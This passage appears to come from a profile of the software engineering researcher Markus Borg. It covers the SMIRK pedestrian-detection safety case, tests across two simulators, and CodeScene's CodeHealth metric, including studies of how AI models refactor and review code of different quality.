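The team tried several versions of the anomaly detector. The first took the whole camera image as input and worked for large changes such as nightfall or fog, but a cone on the road affected the overall reconstruction too little to be detected. The team got the best results by cutting out the detected object and stretching it to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

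Publishing everything was also difficult because none of the partners volunteered to store the images permanently. The team negotiated for a long time before the non-profit organisation AI Sweden agreed to store them.

### How far can a simulator be trusted?

SMIRK's images and system tests all came from one simulator, Pro-SiVIC. Before building SMIRK, Borg had examined whether two simulators would give the same results for PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians and whose design SMIRK follows. Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had already tested PeVi in PreScan. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues repeated the tests in Pro-SiVIC.

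The researchers built nearly the same scene in both simulators, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. It repeatedly combined and altered the most dangerous scenarios, favouring those in which the pedestrian came closer to the car or to the warning zone in front of it, or in which less time remained before a collision. After 40 runs of 150 minutes each, they had 400 collisions or near misses from each simulator.

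PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in a similar number of scenarios from each simulator, 229 from PreScan and 236 from Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each scenario in the other simulator. The table shows the results for the scenarios in which PeVi had failed.

| Failures found in | Repeated in | Total | Still a failure | Pedestrian now detected | No longer dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
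| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |

Only a third of the PreScan failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90 percent of the Pro-SiVIC failures recurred in PreScan. In 38 scenarios, PeVi worked in PreScan but missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. The only general weakness found in both simulators was that PeVi failed whenever the car drove at 72 km/h or faster.

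Some of the disagreement came from the way the simulators model movement and sensors. The time to collision, which depends on the simulated sensor, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of the scenarios moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. The scenes also differed slightly, with a man as the pedestrian in one simulator and a woman with a different running style in the other. The experiment cannot show which simulator is closer to reality, but Borg and colleagues argue that if a system's performance does not carry over to a second simulator, expecting it to carry over to the road would be too optimistic. They recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this advice for a lane-keeping system. Two simulators together predicted the system's failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical vehicle, better than either did alone.

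The SMIRK team did not follow the advice itself, though it encouraged others to move SMIRK to other simulators.

### Is SMIRK safe?

The safety case shows only that the recognition component met nearly all the limits its developers had set in one simulator, with a single upright pedestrian on an empty country road in good weather. One step in the AMLAS argument is to show that the test environment represents the one in which the system will operate. This was easy for SMIRK because both environments were Pro-SiVIC, but it would be among the hardest steps for a real car. Borg and colleagues believe that their requirements would also apply to real vehicles, and that the work on data and on the finished system would change the most.

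The project's GitHub page, RISE's *SMIRK*, carries the warning: "Under no circumstances shall SMIRK be used in real vehicles". The ban is technically justified because the safety case covers only the machine learning. For everything else, the team assumed that the developers fulfil ISO 26262, and it did not check the outside software tools it used. The warning also had a legal purpose, since the industrial partners would probably not have agreed to publication without it.

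The limits themselves are another weakness. The team took the figure of 93 percent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that SMIRK could reach it, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how engineers could do this for an aircraft system that warns pilots of no-entry signs on the ground. The system may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images, the chance that the system misses it altogether is

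P(7 or more misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.00005, for i from 7 to 12

This is below the permitted 0.0002, so a network that detects the sign in 90 percent of images is good enough. The calculation assumes that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker suggests that this assumption can fail, because a detector that rejects a person in one image because of their clothes may well do so again in the next.

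Other researchers have mainly reused SMIRK's images. *Comparing Optical Flow and Deep Learning to Enable Computationally Efficient Traffic Event* (2024) tests methods for recognising traffic situations, using all 5,028 scenarios and real recordings. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) found that the collection does not represent city junctions well enough because it never shows more than one pedestrian. They extended it to MoreSMIRK, which has 104 crossing patterns with up to three people from each side, and used it to classify crossings in real videos. Their criticism applies to reusing the images for city traffic, where the SMIRK team never claimed that its system was safe.

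In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues list SMIRK among earlier applications of such safety methods. They work on newer systems that drive using spoken or written instructions as well as camera images, and argue that existing hand-built safety cases for autonomous driving do not cover the resulting hazards. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is behind it, and the safety case would have to show that the car does not reverse.

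## CodeScene and the adjunct post at Lund

Borg came to CodeScene through TESTOMAT, a test automation project that also involved Adam Tornhill, the company's founder and chief technology officer. CodeScene, based in Malmö, sells a tool for analysing source code. According to the company, Tornhill introduced Borg to it in 2017. In March 2022 the two published *Code Red*, a study of code quality (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), and on 1 November that year Borg became CodeScene's principal researcher. He leads its research on software analytics and on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later.

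At CodeScene, Borg again worked with the kind of data he had used for his doctorate. The company's tool analyzes a project's code together with its version history, and *Code Red* linked both to issue reports.

Borg also works part-time at Lund University. He held this post before he joined CodeScene, since *Code Red* already lists him at both RISE and Lund. His title at Lund varies by source. CodeScene's November 2022 announcement and his ICSE 2027 conference profile call him an adjunct lecturer. Lund University's undated staff page calls him an "adjunct senior lecturer", and CodeScene's undated *Research and insights* page calls him an "adjunct associate professor". The CodeScene page must be later than the announcement, because it credits him with more than 90 reviewed publications and the announcement with more than 70. The titles may be different translations of one Swedish title. Borg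 is also a department editor of the magazine *IEEE Software* and sits on the editorial board of the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, roles he already held when he joined CodeScene.

### How CodeHealth scores a file

Most of Borg's research at the company concerns CodeHealth, its score from 1 to 10 for how easy a source code file is to understand and maintain. CodeScene's tool searches each file for code smells, which are patterns that work but make code hard to read or change. It knows more than 25 of them, depending on the programming language. For example:

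- **Complex Method:** a function with many independent paths through it. The usual limit is nine, which a function reaches with eight simple if-statements.
- **Nested Complexity:** conditions and loops inside one another, normally four levels deep.
- **Bumpy Road:** a function with several separate chunks of nested logic, which probably belong in functions of their own.

A file with no smells scores 10. Each smell lowers the score, severe ones by more, and the worst files come close to 1. For a whole project, CodeScene averages the file scores and gives long files more weight. The metric is proprietary, but users can change the limits and the weight of each smell.

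CodeScene also sorts files into three bands. Files that score below 4 are in the worst band, which it has called "alert", "red" or "unhealthy". In 2022 the limit for healthy code was 8, which CodeScene's staff had set using examples they had scored by hand. The limit is now 9, so "healthy" is a stricter label in the later studies than in *Code Red*.

### *Code Red*

Tornhill and Borg wanted to give managers a reason to pay for better code. They analysed 30,737 files from 39 codebases belonging to CodeScene's customers, in 14 programming languages, with 6 to 12 months of development data from each codebase. For every file, they counted the defects reported in Jira, an issue tracker, and estimated how long developers took to resolve an issue. They measured this time from when a developer marked the issue as in progress to the last change to the file that referred to the issue.

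| Band | Files | Defects per file | Average time per issue | Longest time per issue, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (8 or more) | 27,352 | 0.25 | 5.4 days | 10.5 days |
| Warning (4 to 8) | 3,035 | 0.94 | 9.7 days | 23.6 days |
| Alert (below 4) | 350 | 3.70 | 12.2 days | 90.2 days |

Files in the worst band had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones. Their issues took 124 percent longer to resolve on average, and the longest took about nine times as long as the longest in healthy files.

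These differences are large, but the study does not show that bad code caused them. As Tornhill and Borg acknowledge, frequent repairs may also make code worse. If a developer changed several files at once, the full development time was counted for each file. Defects were counted per file, not per line, and a longer file can contain more of them. Tornhill and Borg checked the effect of size on development time, which correlated much more strongly with CodeHealth (−0.58) than with the number of added lines (0.13). They report no such check for defects. To protect the customers, they also did not disclose how they selected the 39 codebases.

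Borg and other colleagues later roughly doubled the dataset and found that improving code continued to bring benefits even near the top of the scale. He then worked with two master's students at Lund on ways to turn the score into a target. *QUPER-MAn* (Borg, Breid and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model by Björn Regnell, one of Borg's doctoral supervisors, that helps companies decide how well a product has to perform. Phone buyers can compare the speed of two phones but cannot see how maintainable the software is, so the new version shows a company where it stands among CodeScene's customers. The work is at an early stage. Only 29 people answered the survey behind it, and one wrote that maintainability "never appears in requirements".

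### Is code written with AI harder to maintain?

By 2024 many developers were using AI assistants, but earlier studies had mostly measured how much faster developers worked with them. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied how AI assistance affects the next person who has to change the code. Borg ran the experiment with the consultancy Equal Experts, the author Dave Farley and researchers at Lund. Of the 449 volunteers, 151 completed their task, and 95 percent of these were professional developers.

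In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application written in Java. They produced 39 valid solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to 75 other developers, who had to extend them without AI. Forty worked on code written with AI and 35 on code written without it.

The second group of developers took a median of 136 minutes with the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with the other code. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. CodeHealth did not differ significantly either. In the first phase, the developers with AI finished in about 31 percent less time, but they had been chosen because they liked working with AI, so that comparison was not randomised.

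The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Almost half the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. CodeHealth covered the whole application, including files nobody had changed, which made a difference harder to see. The researchers had lowered the limits for two code smells to make the score more sensitive, though.

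Some participants let the AI write a lot of code. One added 10,788 lines, about 90 percent of them comments, tests and an outside library, and another added 3,094. Their solutions had the two highest CodeHealth scores of the first phase, so a high average score does not mean there is little code to maintain.

The experiment ended in January 2025, before agents that complete whole tasks on their own had become common. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents and got a less reassuring result. Four AI models solved programming tasks that built either on human code or on an agent's version of the same code. They did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13 percentage points. The two results can both be right, because the next developer in this study was an agent, not a person.

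Patel and colleagues also found that common measures of code structure mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of problems were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors. They did not test CodeHealth, but it also measures structure and could miss such problems.

### Does AI break bad code more often?

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) examined how well AI handles code of different quality. They took 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions, half of them healthy and half scoring below 9, and asked AI models to refactor them, which means improving the structure without changing what the program does. Each program came with tests, and a refactoring counted as having broken the program if any test failed afterwards.

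The five smaller models, with about 20 to 30 billion parameters, each refactored all 5,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the coding agent Claude Code refactored only 1,000 because of the cost.

| Model | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
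| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% |

All five smaller models broke unhealthy programs significantly more often. The difference was in the same direction for the two Anthropic systems but was not statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was smaller. Claude Code also made cautious changes, often just renaming variables and tidying the layout, which rarely affects the score.

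Borg and colleagues advise companies to use AI first on healthy code, or to improve the code before using AI on it. However, the CodeHealth score is a weak predictor for a single file. The researchers built simple decision trees from CodeHealth, file length and the model's own uncertainty, and these were little better than guessing at predicting which refactorings would fail. Every model also raised the score with all tests still passing more often on the unhealthy programs, since there was more to improve. The programs were short and few scored below 7, so the results are limited evidence about old industrial code in very poor condition.

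An agent can also use CodeHealth while it works. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 programs twice, once without CodeScene's reports on the code smells in each file and once with them. With the reports, the share of refactorings that passed the tests and improved the CodeHealth score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. The agent made fewer cosmetic changes and more structural ones, but it used three to five times as many tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for.

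The reports did harm on the worst code, because they prompted larger changes, which broke more programs. They began to help at scores ranging from 4.9 in C++ to 7.1 in Python. Hagatulah and colleagues also note that their measure of success favours the agent with the reports, because it had been told to improve the score they used to judge it.

### Why bad code costs more to review

Companies increasingly let AI agents review code as well as write it. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, measured what this costs. They collected 465 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 246 open-source repositories. Coding agents had written all of them. Four review agents checked each one for problems with security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent fixed what they had found. The researchers repeated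 the whole process with three AI models and fitted this equation for each:

log(tokens) = constant + β × CodeHealth + γ × log(changed lines) + language + repository

A negative β means that healthier code needs fewer tokens for a change of the same size in the same language and repository. Each extra point of CodeHealth changes the token count by 100 × (e^β − 1) percent. The third column below compares a typical unhealthy pull request (score 2.8) with a typical healthy one (score 9.7).

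| Model | Tokens per extra point | Tokens at 9.7 compared with 2.8 | β | β after adjusting for file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −6.1% | −35.0% | −0.062 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6 | −4.8% | −28.9% | −0.049 | −0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −3.5% | −21.8% | −0.036 | +0.018 |

All three β values in the fourth column differ significantly from zero, though the one for Claude Sonnet 5 only barely does. None in the last column differ significantly from zero.

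The reason is that unhealthy files are much longer, with a median of 2,146 lines in the worst band and 128 in the healthy one. The equation accounts for how many lines a pull request changes, but not for how long the surrounding file is. The agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so finding the context for a small change could take several steps in a long file but only one in a short file. Each step adds text that the model has to process. When the researchers compared only files of similar length, CodeHealth varied too little to show an effect of its own.

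Gullstrand Heander and colleagues believe that poor design leads to long files, which take more tokens to review. Length also affects the score directly, through smells such as overlong functions. If the researchers are right, adjusting for length removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. But some files are long because they contain data tables or automatically generated code, and the study cannot separate these from badly designed ones. The practical advice is more certain than the explanation. Splitting up large files will probably save tokens, but raising a file's score without shortening it may not.

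The researchers also conclude that unhealthy code did not come with larger pull requests. Their sample could hardly have shown a difference, because they had aimed for equal numbers of small, medium and large pull requests in each band. They also did not check whether the agents' comments were correct. The agents wrote about as many comments on unhealthy code as on healthy code, so each comment on unhealthy code cost more, but some of those comments may have been more valuable.

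### Studying a metric that his employer sells

CodeScene has a stake in these results. Its website announces the token study with the headline "Healthy code needs 22 to 35% fewer tokens for agentic code review". That range comes from comparing typical unhealthy pull requests with typical healthy ones, and the two groups also differ greatly in file length.

The paper discloses that CodeScene employs Borg and lists his only contributions as providing resources, checking the work and editing the text. Lo Gullstrand Heander of Lund University carried out the analysis, and the data and programs are public. CodeScene gave the researchers access to its scoring service, and Swedish research programmes funded the work.

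The researchers also registered the token study's hypotheses and methods in advance, as Borg and his co-authors had done for *Echoes of AI*. In the registration of 20 August 2026, they stated that the review agents had not started work, but some had started the day before. They corrected this in September and say that nobody had looked at the results. The registered plan did not include the adjustment for file size, but they reported it even though it weakened their main finding.

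Independent tests of CodeHealth are rare. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that every study they cite in support of the metric has authors from CodeScene. *Code Red* mentions two studies that apparently have none. Al-Boghdady and colleagues found in 2021 that CodeHealth predicted security vulnerabilities in operating systems for small connected devices. A student project at the University of Victoria got clearer results with CodeScene's metric than with the individual warnings of SonarQube, a competing tool. Neither study tested whether healthy code saves development time or helps AI.

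A partly independent test of CodeHealth used code that experts had already rated for a dataset by Schnappinger and colleagues. CodeHealth agreed with the experts' combined judgement better than competing metrics or the average individual expert did. The ratings came from outside CodeScene, but Borg and Tornhill helped make the comparison.

### Cars and the EU AI Act

Borg still works on his earlier subject, quality assurance for systems that contain machine learning. His ICSE 2027 profile lists "maintainability guardrails for coding agents" first, but it also includes this earlier subject, especially where car safety standards or the EU AI Act apply. The profile still presents SMIRK as his open-source demonstrator and mentions the tools at Ericsson that grew out of his work on issue assignment.

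The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, training data and technical documentation. The SMIRK team had to cover these areas in its safety case too. Borg wrote two papers on the Act with Matthias Wagner, both listed in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026). The first, also with Per Runeson, introduced the law to software engineers in *IEEE Software* in early 2024, before the Act came into force that August. The second, also with Rushali Gupta, Emelie Engström and Michal Lysek, concerns how ready industry was for the high-risk requirements and includes a study of one company.
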